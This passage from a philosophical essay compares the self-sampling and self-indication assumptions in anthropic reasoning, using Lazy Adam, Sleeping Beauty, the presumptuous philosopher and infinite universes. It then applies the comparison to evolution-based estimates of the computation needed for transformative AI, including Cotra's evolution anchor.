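| Likelihood of being one of the first two | 1 | one in a billion |
| Credence after considering birth rank | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |

Under the self-sampling assumption, Adam should be almost certain that a deer will come. If his plan involved enough possible descendants, he could expect it to work morning after morning, although even odds of success on ten mornings would require about 10⁴⁰ of them. He therefore seems able to make deer appear by making plans about his family.

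Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, denies that Adam has any such power. We know that many people were born after the first two, so if the first two had tried this, we could be confident that no deer came. Adam would have expected one only because he did not know about us. To him, the resolution is a sign that a deer will come, but it does not cause this, just as a falling barometer does not cause rain. Bostrom adds that any method of probabilistic reasoning misleads some of its users. If ninety prisoners are in blue cells and ten are in red ones, all hundred should bet that their own cell is blue, even though the ten in red cells will lose.

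This answers the charge of magic, but Adam is still almost certain of something with a known chance of one in ten thousand. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) compares SSA to a rule that tells people who feel lucky to be 90% confident that a coin will land heads. That rule is wrong however the coin lands, because 90% is an unreasonable credence. Bostrom himself calls SSA's advice to Adam deeply counterintuitive.

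Brewer and colleagues defend the factor 1/*N*_total in much the same way as Bostrom. If 200 trillion people eventually live, the first 200 billion will wrongly expect an early end, but they are only one in a thousand of the total. Someone from Monaco who knew nothing else about the sizes of countries might likewise be 75% confident that it had more people than the United States. Brewer and colleagues say that such errors normally result from unusual data, and that good background knowledge limits them because 1/*N*_total is a fairly modest factor. In Lazy Adam, however, a factor of a billion overwhelms even excellent background knowledge. Adam also can't use SSA to conclude that he is probably one of the unlucky few, because under SSA it is almost certain that his world has only two people, both of whom are right.

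The conflict with known chances is clearest in Bostrom's case of Quantum Joe. Joe is alone in the universe with a quantum device that has a one in ten chance of producing a zero. Any other digit will trigger a machine that makes ten thousand copies of him. SSA gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor of zero. The philosopher David Lewis held that your credence in an event should match its known chance unless you have a special kind of information about it. Bostrom replies that Joe does have such information, because he knows his place among all observers, and the physical chance does not reflect that. This makes SSA consistent with Lewis's principle. But Joe has learned nothing about the device itself, so the reply will not persuade anyone who thinks his credence in zero should stay at one in ten.

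Milan Ćirković has objected that nobody could be sure enough of such arrangements for the reasoning to apply, and that Adam should doubt that he will have so many descendants. *Alternatives* answers with a more realistic case. A bomb will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, and humanity faces few other dangers. Before applying SSA, the odds are 49 to 1 against 47. If survival would mean a thousand times as many people as have lived so far, SSA changes the odds to about 20 to 1 in favour of 47.

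All these cases depend on there being few observers elsewhere. If a trillion people live on other planets and belong to Adam's reference class, two billion descendants would enlarge the class by only 0.2%, and he should expect a deer with a probability close to the usual one in ten thousand. In a universe as large as cosmologists suspect, SSA might therefore never have implications as strange as those in Adam's case. But it is odd that Adam's expectations about a deer should depend on whether people live in other galaxies and belong to his reference class.

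### Who belongs in the reference class?

There is no agreed rule for who belongs in the reference class, and the choice affects both the estimate of *p* and what the doomsday argument predicts. Brewer and colleagues show that the argument applies separately to *Homo sapiens* and to the whole genus *Homo*, with a different total and birth rank for each. If our descendants become so different that they no longer belong to our class, even a correct doomsday argument would predict only that few more people like us will be born, not that our descendants will die out.

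With nearly any reference class, SSA supports solipsism, the view that you are the only conscious being. If about 10¹¹ people have lived, the likelihood of being you is 10⁻¹¹, but if you are the only one, it is 1. Lacki shows that a credence of one in a billion in solipsism would rise to about 99%. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that SSA favors solipsism but describe the evidence as weak. The evidence is weak only for someone whose initial credence in solipsism is far below one in 10¹¹. Lacki also suggests a better reply, that a lone mind could imagine any life, so solipsism does not make it likely that the mind would imagine yours. This reply works only if we compare detailed theories about who experiences what, which SSA by itself does not require.

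SSA also treats people who have died differently from people who never existed. Suppose God creates a hundred people in the dark and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he kills ninety of them, and if it lands tails, he spares everyone. The survivors should favour tails by 10 to 1. Now suppose he instead creates only ten people if the coin lands heads and a hundred if tails. The people left at the end are in the same position as before, but under SSA their odds are even. The only difference is that in the first case, ninety other people were briefly alive. A defender of SSA can reply that a survivor was at risk of dying, whereas nobody is at risk of never being created. This is the same disagreement about a guaranteed place, and SSA assumes an answer to it without justification.

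### Observer-moments and narrower classes

Bostrom's own solution is to apply self-sampling to observer-moments, short stretches of an observer's experience. Under his *strong self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all those in its class. For example, a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another should be two-thirds confident, at any moment, that he is in the first.

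In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom uses this idea to let a person's reference class change as they learn more. In God's Coin Toss, no one knows at first which room they are in, and the odds of heads and tails are even. When you learn that your room is one of the first ten, your reference class shrinks to the observer-moments in which someone knows this about their own room, so the odds stay even. Changing the reference class in this way also blocks the doomsday argument and restores Adam's ordinary expectations about deer.

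Bostrom sees that the reference class must not be too narrow. If it contained only observer-moments indistinguishable from your own, the cosmological argument for SSA would fail, because everyone in your class would measure 2.7 kelvin on either theory. He illustrates this with three people in three rooms. On one theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and on the other the numbers are reversed. Someone with a black beard should favour the first theory by 2 to 1, so the class must include people with white beards.

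These two requirements conflict. Suppose God creates a thousand people whichever way the coin lands. If it lands heads, he crowds them into rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he gives each a separate room from 1 to 1,000. A low room number should now favour heads by 100 to 1, by the same reasoning as in the example of the beards. Your class must include people in the other rooms to get that answer, but exclude them to keep the odds even in the original coin toss. The only relevant difference between the two cases is how many people exist if the coin lands heads, and Bostrom gives no independent reason why that should determine who belongs in your class. It seems we must first decide which answer we want and then choose the class that produces it.

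Bostrom accepts that the choice of reference class may be partly subjective, but points out that reasonable people can also have different priors. The comparison only partly supports him, because people with different priors usually move closer to agreement as they share more evidence, since they agree on its likelihood. If they have different reference classes, they may disagree about that likelihood too, and more evidence can then increase their disagreement.

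A narrower class would also remove some of the evidence about evolution. Carter's argument relies on our having evolved after about 4.5 billion years. If our class contains only observers who know they evolved that late, they all share this date, so we can't use it to infer how hard evolution is.

### Lacki's fine-graining

Lacki tries to do without a general rule of self-sampling. He keeps your credences about what the world contains separate from your credences about where you are in it. Finding out where you are changes only the second kind. To test a theory about the world, he divides the theory into detailed versions that each specify who observes what, and rejects the versions that conflict with what particular individuals have observed.

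Lacki illustrates this with a hundred cosmologists at a conference. Each draws a ball from the same urn, looks at it and puts it back. The urn contains either one ball, numbered 1, or ten, numbered 1 to 10. If it contains one ball, everyone must draw number 1. If it contains ten, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sets of draws, and you draw number 1 in a tenth of them. Drawing number 1 therefore favours the one-ball hypothesis by 10 to 1. SSA gives the same answer, but Lacki gets it by counting possibilities, without assuming that you are a random cosmologist.

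The doomsday argument fails under this treatment. If at least 109 billion people ever live, somebody will be the 109 billionth, however many come later. Learning that you are that person tells you where you are in history, but it does not conflict with any detailed version of a theory with a long future. By the same reasoning, Adam learns nothing about the deer from being one of the first two people.

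The method works best when we can identify the observers before they make their observations. Lacki's cosmologists have names, but if they were exact copies of one another, all you would know is that somebody had drawn ball 1. With a hundred draws, that is nearly certain even if there are ten balls. Lacki proposes giving identical observers labels, perhaps based on their locations. For the evolution of intelligence, the answer would depend on which labels we chose. Each detailed version of a theory could list which planets produce intelligence. If Earth already has a label, it succeeds in a fraction *p* of the versions, which is Whitmire's likelihood. If we could be on whichever planet succeeds, every version with at least one success fits our evidence, which is SSA's result. We can't tell which description is right from fine-graining alone. In the fuller version of the method, Lacki gives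 weights to the places where you might be and describes these weights as a probabilistic reference class, so we still have to choose a reference class.

### Giving up ordinary updating

Bostrom's narrower classes and Lacki's fine-graining give the same answer in God's Coin Toss.

| | Credence in heads before you see your room number | Credence in heads after you see that it is from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
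| SSA with everyone in the class | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |
| Narrower classes or fine-graining | 50% | 50% |

The last row breaks the usual rule for learning from evidence, although it looks the most sensible. Before you see your room number, you think you are certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and have a 1% chance of being in one if it landed tails. You should therefore be glad to accept a bet that wins you $1 on heads and loses you $10 on tails, and is cancelled if your room number is above 10. When you see a low number, your credence in heads is still 50%, so the bet now has an expected loss of $4.50 and you would pay $4 to get out of it. A bookmaker who knows no more than you do can take $4 from everyone in a low room, whichever way the coin landed, and risks nothing on anyone else.

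Bostrom replies that someone who sees their room number also loses information, since they can no longer truthfully think "I am now in the dark", so they are not simply adding a fact to what they knew. Lacki would say that a single calculation should not combine facts about the coin with facts about your location. Both replies are coherent, but we normally learn things without worrying that time has passed or that we have found out where we are. Without a rule for when these changes matter, the same replies could be used to block almost any inference.

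*Alternatives* argues that no choice of reference class avoids the problem. It imagines an Adam who does not know who he is or when he lives. He considers whether the first human has no descendants or enough to bring the total to ten billion people. If he rejects SIA, he has no reason to favour the larger population, so when he learns that he is the first human, he should favour having no descendants by ten billion to one. Excluding future people from his reference class does not help, because before he learned who he was, he might have been one of them. The paper concludes that only SIA, which cancels this shift, avoids the paradoxes. That conclusion holds if Adam updates in the usual way, which Bostrom and Lacki deny.

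A more radical response is that reason does not compel us to adopt any particular credences about which of several observers we are. *Against Self-Location* (2024) defends this view and argues that scientists should be cautious about strong conclusions that depend on SSA. It makes an exception for ordinary cases, such as a driver who treats herself as a random sample of the drivers on a motorway to predict how fast each lane will move. If this view is right, we need not follow SSA in treating our existence as neutral evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. But the objection applies equally to SIA's claim that our existence strongly favours easy evolution.

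## What are the objections to the self-indication assumption, and can they be met?

Under SIA, Adam should assign the deer's appearance its ordinary probability. Having billions of descendants would make him less likely to be one of the first two people but more likely, by the same factor, to exist at all, so the two effects cancel. The main objections to SIA concern cases where nothing offsets the extra weight it gives to larger populations, including the evolution of intelligence.

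### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known support for SIA comes from a puzzle about one person, Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, giving her a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

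The philosopher Adam Elga, who made the puzzle famous in 2000, argued for one third:

1. Suppose someone tells Beauty that the coin landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would seem exactly alike to her, so she should think them equally likely.
2. Suppose someone tells her instead that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until that night to toss it. She would then be predicting the toss of a fair coin, and should think heads and tails equally likely.
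3. So Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails are all equally likely, and each has a probability of one third.

SIA gives the same answer if we count wakings instead of people, since Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty should keep her probability for heads at one half. On Sunday she was already certain that she would wake, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. Lewis gives the Monday waking after heads a probability of one half and the two tails wakings one quarter each. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, the odds become 2 to 1 for heads, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Lewis accepted this because he thought that learning the day gives Beauty information about the future that the coin's known chance does not reflect. Bostrom defends Quantum Joe's confidence in the same way.

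This consequence is harder to accept when there are more wakings. Suppose tails leads to a million wakings. If Beauty reasons as Lewis does, then once she learns it is the first day, she should be 99.9999% confident that a coin not yet tossed will land heads. In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Matthew Adelstein replaces the coin with a poker game at the end of the first day. The researchers will keep waking Beauty forever unless the game produces ten royal flushes in a row. By the same reasoning, when she learns it is the first day, she should be certain that the game will produce them.

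Later defenders of Elga's answer added a variant in which the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. Each combination of day and result then has a probability of one quarter. If they tell her that the combination of heads and Tuesday is ruled out, the other three remain equally likely, and her credence in heads is one third. She now knows the same things she would know on waking in the original puzzle. Someone who prefers one half must explain why it matters that the original Beauty would have slept through Tuesday if the coin had landed heads.

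But Elga's answer also becomes harder to accept as the number of wakings grows. With a million wakings after tails, it implies that Beauty should be 99.9999% confident of tails as soon as she wakes, before anyone tells her anything. Someone who accepts one third in the original puzzle seems committed to accepting this too.

### The doomsday argument and the reference class

SIA also cancels the doomsday argument. Olum shows this by multiplying the prior for each possible total number of humans by two factors:

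posterior ∝ prior × *N*_total × (1/*N*_total) = prior

Under SIA, your existence is more likely the more people there are in total, by a factor of *N*_total. In the doomsday argument, the likelihood of your birth rank is 1/*N*_total, so the two factors cancel. In Bostrom's example, the odds start at 19 to 1 in favor of 200 trillion people over 200 billion. SIA raises them to 19,000 to 1, and taking your birth rank into account returns them to 19 to 1. The risk of early extinction is then whatever we would estimate from studying wars, asteroids and other dangers.

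In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom says this cancellation may be the best thing about SIA. He points out that it works only if you know your birth rank. We know roughly how many humans lived before us, but not how many observers lived before us in the whole universe, so nothing cancels the extra probability SIA gives to universes with more observers. Bradley Monton argued that the doomsday argument works even without knowledge of birth rank. *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* (Bradley 2005) defends Bostrom and argues that Monton's version fails.

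Another advantage of SIA is that it does not need a reference class. Olum imagines that God creates ten humans if a coin lands heads, and the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You find that you are human. Under SSA, your credence in heads should be 99% if chimpanzees belong in your reference class and 50% if they do not. Under SIA it is 50% in both cases, because there are ten humans either way.

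Olum also argues that SSA makes your credence jump abruptly. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten billion people on tails and some known number, *n*, on heads. If *n* is zero, you can be certain of tails. Under SIA, your credence in heads is *n*/(*n* + 10¹⁰), which falls smoothly to zero as *n* does. Under SSA, it stays at one half for every *n* down to 1, then drops to zero when *n* is zero. A defender of SSA can reply that a world with one observer really is different from a world with none, because nobody can find themselves in an empty world.

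Olum's argument from symmetry is harder to answer. In the experiment where you had a guaranteed place, you were special because, if the experimenter filled a thousand rooms, nearly everyone else got in by luck and could not reason as you did. In God's Coin Toss, everybody is in the same position, so Olum concludes that coming into existence is like being picked from the pool.

### The presumptuous philosopher

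Bostrom's main objection is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates, T1 and T2, with no reason to prefer either. Both describe a finite universe, but T1 implies a trillion trillion observers and T2 a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the self-indication assumption already makes T2 about a trillion times more likely.

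Under SIA the philosopher is right. Bostrom finds this unacceptable, because nothing anyone has observed would be surprising if T1 were true. Even if an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of error favoured T1, the odds would still be about a million to one for T2.

Bostrom thinks SIA mistakenly treats you as if you were chosen at random from all *possible* observers. Suppose a messenger chose a possible observer at random, checked whether that observer existed, and reported back. A report that the observer existed would favour T2. But the messenger could have reported that the observer did not exist, whereas you could never have discovered that you did not exist.

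Adelstein answers by imagining an enormous number of eggs. On one hypothesis they all hatch into people, and on the other only a few million do. If you hatch, you seem to have excellent evidence that they all hatch. Now suppose that everyone in the eggs was conscious for a few seconds beforehand and worked out what hatching would show. The inference would then clearly be correct, and Adelstein argues that its correctness can't depend on those few seconds.

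Someone who accepts SSA can explain why the few seconds of consciousness matter. If everyone in the eggs was briefly conscious, they were all actual observers on both hypotheses, so hatching is like surviving in the case where God kills ninety people. Without those seconds, the people in the eggs that never hatched were never observers. The story makes SSA's distinction between dying and never existing look arbitrary, but anyone who already accepts that distinction can resist Adelstein's conclusion.

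### Is the inference to easy evolution presumptuous?

In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković describe a second case that is closer to the question about evolution. Theories T3 and T4 agree about the size of the universe, but observers are a trillion times denser if T4 is true. On either theory, the universe certainly contains a great many civilisations, because it is so large, but they are so sparse that we should not expect to see another one. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand that an experiment will favour T4, but it favours T3. Although the experiment has only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, the philosopher still gives T3 a probability of about one in a million and accepts the same bet again.

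The two theories could equally be about *p*. Suppose the universe has 10⁶⁰ planets with life, 10²² of them in the part we can see, and *p* is either 10⁻²⁵ or 10⁻³⁷. The expected number of civilisations is then 10³⁵ or 10²³, and either way we would almost certainly see no others. If nothing else limits the number of civilisations, SIA gives odds of a trillion to one in favour of the larger value. Someone who accepts those odds would disagree with biologists just as the philosopher disagrees with the physicists.

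*p* is a biological fact that we could test, but that doesn't distinguish this case from the philosopher's, because the physicists can test their theories too, and that is why the philosopher looks foolish. Testing does limit how much SIA matters, because strong enough evidence can outweigh it. SIA favours *p* = 0.1 over *p* = 10⁻¹² by 10¹¹ to 1. If astronomers could examine the full histories of planets with life, finding no intelligence on any of 241 planets would be enough to tip the odds towards *p* = 10⁻¹². No such survey could distinguish 10⁻²⁵ from 10⁻³⁷, so SIA's result would stand for very small values of *p*.

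The priors are also different. In Bostrom's story, physics gives both theories equal support, but we have no biological theory for how to spread our credence over *p*. Odds of a trillion to one are less embarrassing here, since they override ignorance instead of a considered scientific judgement. That doesn't make the reasoning sound, because if biologists developed a theory that gave the two values equal support, SIA would still favour the larger by a trillion to one.

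### Should we expect a smaller universe?

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories are equally likely to begin with. As in God's Coin Toss, his reason is that he treats people who might have existed like people who do, whereas Bostrom does not.

Olum doubts, however, that the theories start out equally likely. He imagines a crank who believes that every planet has 10^(10¹⁰⁰) copies on "other planes". Under SIA, the crank can admit that scientists are almost certainly right to reject the theory and still be confident that it is true, unless its prior probability is below one in 10^(10¹⁰⁰). Olum suggests that the prior may well be that low. If a stranger offered you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you would refuse, and you would probably refuse ten million dollars as well. So your suspicion must grow at least as fast as the promised payment. If the prior probability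 of a universe is likewise inversely proportional to its size, this cancels the extra weight SIA gives to larger universes, and the experiment is worth doing.

Bostrom and Ćirković object that science has no such preference for small universes. Occam's razor is a rule against unnecessary assumptions, not unnecessary matter, and most cosmologists are comfortable with an infinite universe. Olum's proposal also fails for T3 and T4, under which the universe is the same size. To handle that case, a theory's prior probability would have to fall as the number of *observers* it implies rises, which would cancel SIA entirely and bring back the doomsday argument.

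This reply is decisive for evolution, because offsetting SIA would take prior odds of 10¹¹ to 1 in favour of *p* = 10⁻¹² over *p* = 0.1. A general suspicion of large numbers does not justify those odds, though biology might one day.

Ćirković had already criticised the comparison with the stranger in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001). He says he would happily hand over the dollar unless something else about the stranger made him suspicious, and that SIA still lends support to the crank. A defender of SIA can point out that expected-value reasoning has a similar problem, since anyone can promise a payoff large enough to outweigh its improbability. But that problem is about what to do, while accepting the crank's argument means believing the theory.

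Ćirković also gives an astronomical example. In 1999 there was some evidence that stars with planets were chemically unusual, but astronomers who accepted SIA would have been inclined to assume that planets were common. Ćirković thought this showed how SIA could mislead research. Surveys have since found planets around most stars, so the assumption would have been correct, although one success is hardly a test of SIA.

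Olum also thinks our expectations should not depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, as they can under SSA. Suppose God's coin is a quantum device. If only one outcome happens, SSA makes you 99% confident of heads once you see a low room number. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen and both groups of people exist, so SSA agrees with SIA that the odds are even. Bostrom and Ćirković think this dependence could be useful. If physics gave a universe with observers a probability of only 10⁻³⁰, our existence would be strong evidence that more than one outcome happens.

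### Accepting the philosopher's conclusion

Adelstein accepts the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion and does not find it especially strange. He draws on Joe Carlsmith, who is also inclined to accept it, as a drawback of a simple theory whose rivals have worse consequences.

One of their replies is that nobody should be certain of SIA. Suppose you give it 90% credence and give the other 10% to a rule that leaves the odds even. Your credence in T1 is then 5%, not one in a trillion, so the experiment is well worth doing. Now suppose the result favours T1, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. If that result can also count against SIA, you should become more than 99.99% confident in T1 and almost give up SIA. If SIA is a rule of reasoning that no experiment could refute, your credence in T1 rises only to about 10%. Uncertainty about SIA therefore removes the philosopher's extreme confidence,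 but the philosopher may still resist the experimental result.

They also reply that SSA can be just as presumptuous. Under SSA, we would have to reject astronomers' evidence of a vast civilisation and, in an example from Adelstein, archaeologists' evidence that quadrillions of people very like us lived in prehistoric times.

In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021) compare the two assumptions more directly by asking whether our existence is evidence for one universe or for four. SIA favours four by 4 to 1, however likely life is. SSA is neutral if every universe has an observer, but favours four by about 3.4 to 1 if each has only a one in ten chance of having one. So SSA can also favour a larger reality when life is rare. If *p* were 10⁻⁴⁰, SSA would favour a universe of 10³⁴ planets with life over one of 10²² by about a trillion to one, just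 as SIA does. Isaacs and colleagues still consider it a major objection to SIA that it supports huge worlds *regardless* of the details of our evidence.

Adelstein sees an important difference between the paradoxes of SSA and those of SIA. Under SSA, Adam can be confident about a deer that has not yet appeared. SIA does not allow such predictions, but it does allow extreme confidence about the past. If a vast population was to be created elsewhere only after a long run of royal flushes in a poker game a century ago, someone who accepts SIA should think that the run occurred. Adelstein compares this with believing, from the evidence left behind, that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. The comparison is fair for someone who already thinks that their existence is evidence of this kind, but critics of SIA deny that it is.

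### Infinite universes

All these examples involve finite populations, but the universe may well be infinite. Under SIA, if you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many people in your situation, you should become certain that you live in one.

Suppose one universe has 10²⁴ such people, and you think a larger universe is a trillion times less likely. If the larger one has 10⁴⁰ people, SIA still favours it by 10,000 to 1. If it has 10¹⁰⁰, the odds are 10⁶⁴ to 1. The odds grow without limit as the larger universe's population does, so any finite universe ends up with a probability of zero. Evidence for a finite universe, however strong, could never raise that probability. Bostrom objects that whether the universe is infinite is an open scientific question, which nobody can settle by noticing that they exist.

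Adelstein goes further and argues that SIA supports the view that every *possible* person exists. He notes that some philosophers and physicists already hold theories that imply this, such as David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real. He also responds to Grace's argument that the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us. If there are infinitely many people at our stage whether the filter is early or late, he argues, SIA does not favor a late one.

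Using infinity to escape Grace's conclusion also undermines the argument that intelligence evolves easily. On an endless list of planets with life, about one planet in ten has a civilisation if *p* is 0.1, and about one in a trillion does if *p* is 10⁻¹². Either way there are infinitely many civilisations, and we can pair those under one hypothesis one to one with those under the other. Counting civilisations therefore no longer favours either hypothesis. We might treat the two infinities as equal, which leaves the odds even, or say that SIA gives no answer.

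Infinity also makes it hard to compare hypotheses about what we are. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* discusses Boltzmann brains, which would form by chance in nearly empty space, with false memories. Whether we are Boltzmann brains or live on a planet, an infinite universe could contain infinitely many people with exactly our experiences. It is then not clear how to compare the two hypotheses, or how to justify saying, as we would like to, that our experiences make it much more likely that we live on a planet.

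One possible response is to give Boltzmann brains less weight, instead of treating everyone in your situation as equally likely to be you. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine several ways of doing this. They find that it helps against scepticism but creates new puzzles about when our credences should match known chances.

### Comparing densities

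A more common response is to compare the density of observers. This means counting the civilisations that each hypothesis predicts in a large region of space and taking the ratio of the two counts. If the ratio approaches a fixed value as the region grows, that value replaces the ratio of the totals. For *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 10⁻¹², the ratio is 10¹¹ to 1 in any large region, so SIA again favours easy evolution by that factor.

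Ćirković added observer densities to the presumptuous philosopher story to strengthen the case against SIA. If there were a trillion trillion trillion observers in the observable universe, there would be about 10²⁵ in each galaxy and at least 10¹⁵ in every habitable planetary system, which is wildly implausible. This shows that SIA cannot be our only guide to how many observers there are, but its defenders never claimed it was. They apply it alongside ordinary evidence, which here counts heavily against the higher density.

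Using densities changes SIA more than it may seem to. The table compares the results, assuming that intelligent life is nearly certain to evolve somewhere on every hypothesis and that SSA's reference class is evolved intelligent beings.

| Hypotheses compared | SSA | SIA with totals | SIA with densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universe a trillion times larger, with the same *p* | 1 to 1 | 10¹² to 1 | 1 to 1 |
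| An infinite universe over a finite one, with the same *p* | 1 to 1 | certainty | 1 to 1 |
| *p* = 0.1 over *p* = 10⁻¹², in the same finite universe | 1 to 1 | 10¹¹ to 1 | 10¹¹ to 1 |
| *p* = 0.1 over *p* = 10⁻¹², in an infinite universe | 1 to 1 | no clear answer | 10¹¹ to 1 |

When SIA uses densities, it no longer favours T2 over T1 if they differ only in the size of the universe, and it no longer implies certainty that the universe is infinite. But it still favours T4 over T3, so the objection still applies to evolution.

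The method also needs a justification for favoring universes with a higher density of observers. The original argument for SIA, that more observers mean more chances to exist, doesn't provide one, because two infinite universes each offer infinitely many chances, however densely observers are packed into them.

It also assumes that the universe looks much the same everywhere on a large enough scale. An infinite set has no proportions until we put it in some order. Even if only one planet in a trillion has a civilisation, we could list infinitely many planets so that every second one does, because we would never run out of either kind. If the universe is uniform, counting planets in larger and larger regions of space provides a natural order. In some theories of inflation the universe is not uniform, and different ways of expanding the region give different ratios. Cosmologists call this the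 measure problem, and Isaacs and colleagues describe it as an important open question.

A recent dispute suggests another way to reach the same result. Isaacs and colleagues prove that, under conditions they consider reasonable, life in a universe where life was unlikely to arise is evidence for many universes. Schwarz disputes those conditions in *The tyranny of the objective*. He asks whether, before considering your evidence, you should allow for being somewhere with no observers. If not, a lone universe must be inhabited, but the proof requires its prior probability of having life to be small. If so, then when only one of two universes is inhabited, you might have been in the empty one. That makes your evidence less likely than it would be in a lone inhabited universe, but the proof requires it to be equally likely in both cases.

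Schwarz does not choose between these options, but the choice matters for evolution. If you allow for empty places and treat every planet with life as equally likely to be yours, the probability that yours has intelligence is *p*, however many planets there are. Your existence is then no evidence about the size of the universe, but it favours *p* = 0.1 over *p* = 10⁻¹² by 10¹¹ to 1, the same ratio as the density method gives. However, it is hard to explain in what sense you could have been on a planet where nobody evolved. And if there are infinitely many planets, you cannot divide your credence equally among them, because any equal share above zero would add up to more than 1.

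## How much does the choice change a forecast of AI?

A high value of *p* would mean that evolution usually produces intelligence on planets with life. Whether engineers can do the same depends partly on their method, so Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the evolutionary argument. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success is a sign that workable designs for intelligence are common enough to find, whatever method engineers use. The more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could run variation and selection on computers fast enough to match what natural selection did.

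### What each version still needs

Even if we knew that *p* was 0.5, the argument from problem difficulty would need evidence from outside biology that engineers search much more efficiently than evolution, which ran for hundreds of millions of years across an enormous number of animals.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if we have enough computing power to simulate evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 how much that would take. If all 10¹⁹ insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, and they allowed ten times that number for all animals. Simulating a neuron takes about one arithmetic operation a second in models that treat groups of neurons as units, and about 10¹⁰ in very detailed ones. To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. They give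 the lower figure as 10³¹, but their inputs imply 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

Engineers would not have to copy evolution's waste, though. Natural selection is not directed at intelligence. Much of its power goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that are always fatal. In dangerous surroundings, animals often die before they can benefit from an ability to learn. Shulman and Bostrom expect that avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25, and the argument may require as many as 30. Evolution also already had a realistic environment, whereas engineers would have to simulate one or find a simpler substitute.

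### Luck that engineers do not need

A low *p* would not show that AI is hard to build, because *p* covers everything that has to go right on a planet after life begins. Intelligence may need a stable climate, plenty of oxygen and a long interval without a large meteor impact. Organisms also have to evolve many-celled bodies and a way to supply the cells with energy. Engineers already have computers and electricity, so they can ignore all of this. They can also dissect the nervous systems that evolution has produced, as Shulman notes, even if the first one arose by an astronomically unlikely accident.

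Let *d* be the probability that a planet that has nervous systems and stays habitable will produce human-level intelligence. Anyone planning to rerun evolution from the first neurons needs to know *d*, not *p*. Since *p* also includes the earlier requirements, *d* can't be lower than *p*, but it may be far higher. If only one living planet in a trillion develops nervous systems and stays habitable, and half of those produce human-level intelligence, *p* is 5 × 10⁻¹³ but *d* is 0.5.

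So a high *p* supports both versions of the argument, while a low *p* counts against them only if the rare part is the design of minds. Shulman and Bostrom think climate and meteors are unlikely to conceal a problem for AI designers. They are a little less sure about neurons, because computer models that predict the behaviour of single neurons well might still leave out something important.

### The evolution anchor

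In 2020 the idea of rerunning evolution became part of a numerical forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the algorithms of that year. ("Transformative" means having effects at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution.) She compared six hypotheses, each based on a biological quantity such as the processing power of the human brain or the size of the human genome. The most demanding was the evolution anchor, the total computation that all animal brains have performed since neurons first appeared:

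1. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. For most of that time our ancestors were probably tiny, so Cotra used nematode worms as a stand-in. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any moment, and each performs about 10⁴ operations a second.
3. Together they perform 10²⁵ operations a second, which gives 10⁴¹ over the whole period.

The simplest neuron models in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate lead to about 3 × 10⁴¹, so the two calculations agree closely.

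Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. She gave 80% to the five hypotheses that required less computation, and the last 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total computation would not be enough, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. She could see a case for raising that last figure to 25%, but not to 50%. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ operations, less than one second's worth of evolution, and a second of evolution should have produced nothing cleverer than the earliest animals with neurons. She also thought that animal populations had been far larger than an efficient search would need. According to a summary of her report by the research group Epoch AI, her overall forecast was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and about 78% by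 2100.

The figure of 10⁴¹ operations mattered mainly as an upper bound, and Cotra did not expect anyone to need that many. Someone who doubted every method that used less computation could still agree that evolution had found intelligence with a known, finite amount of computation, and that engineers should be able to match it.

### The cost of the failures

The bound holds only if a rerun would probably succeed. The researcher Ege Erdil asked whether observation selection effects undermine it, since the history of a successful planet shows the cost of that success but not of all the failures elsewhere. If each rerun succeeds with probability *d*, an engineer needs 1/*d* attempts on average, at 10⁴¹ operations each. If one planet in a million succeeds after nervous systems appear, the expected cost is

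10⁴¹ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁴⁷

operations. If one in a trillion does, it is 10⁵³.

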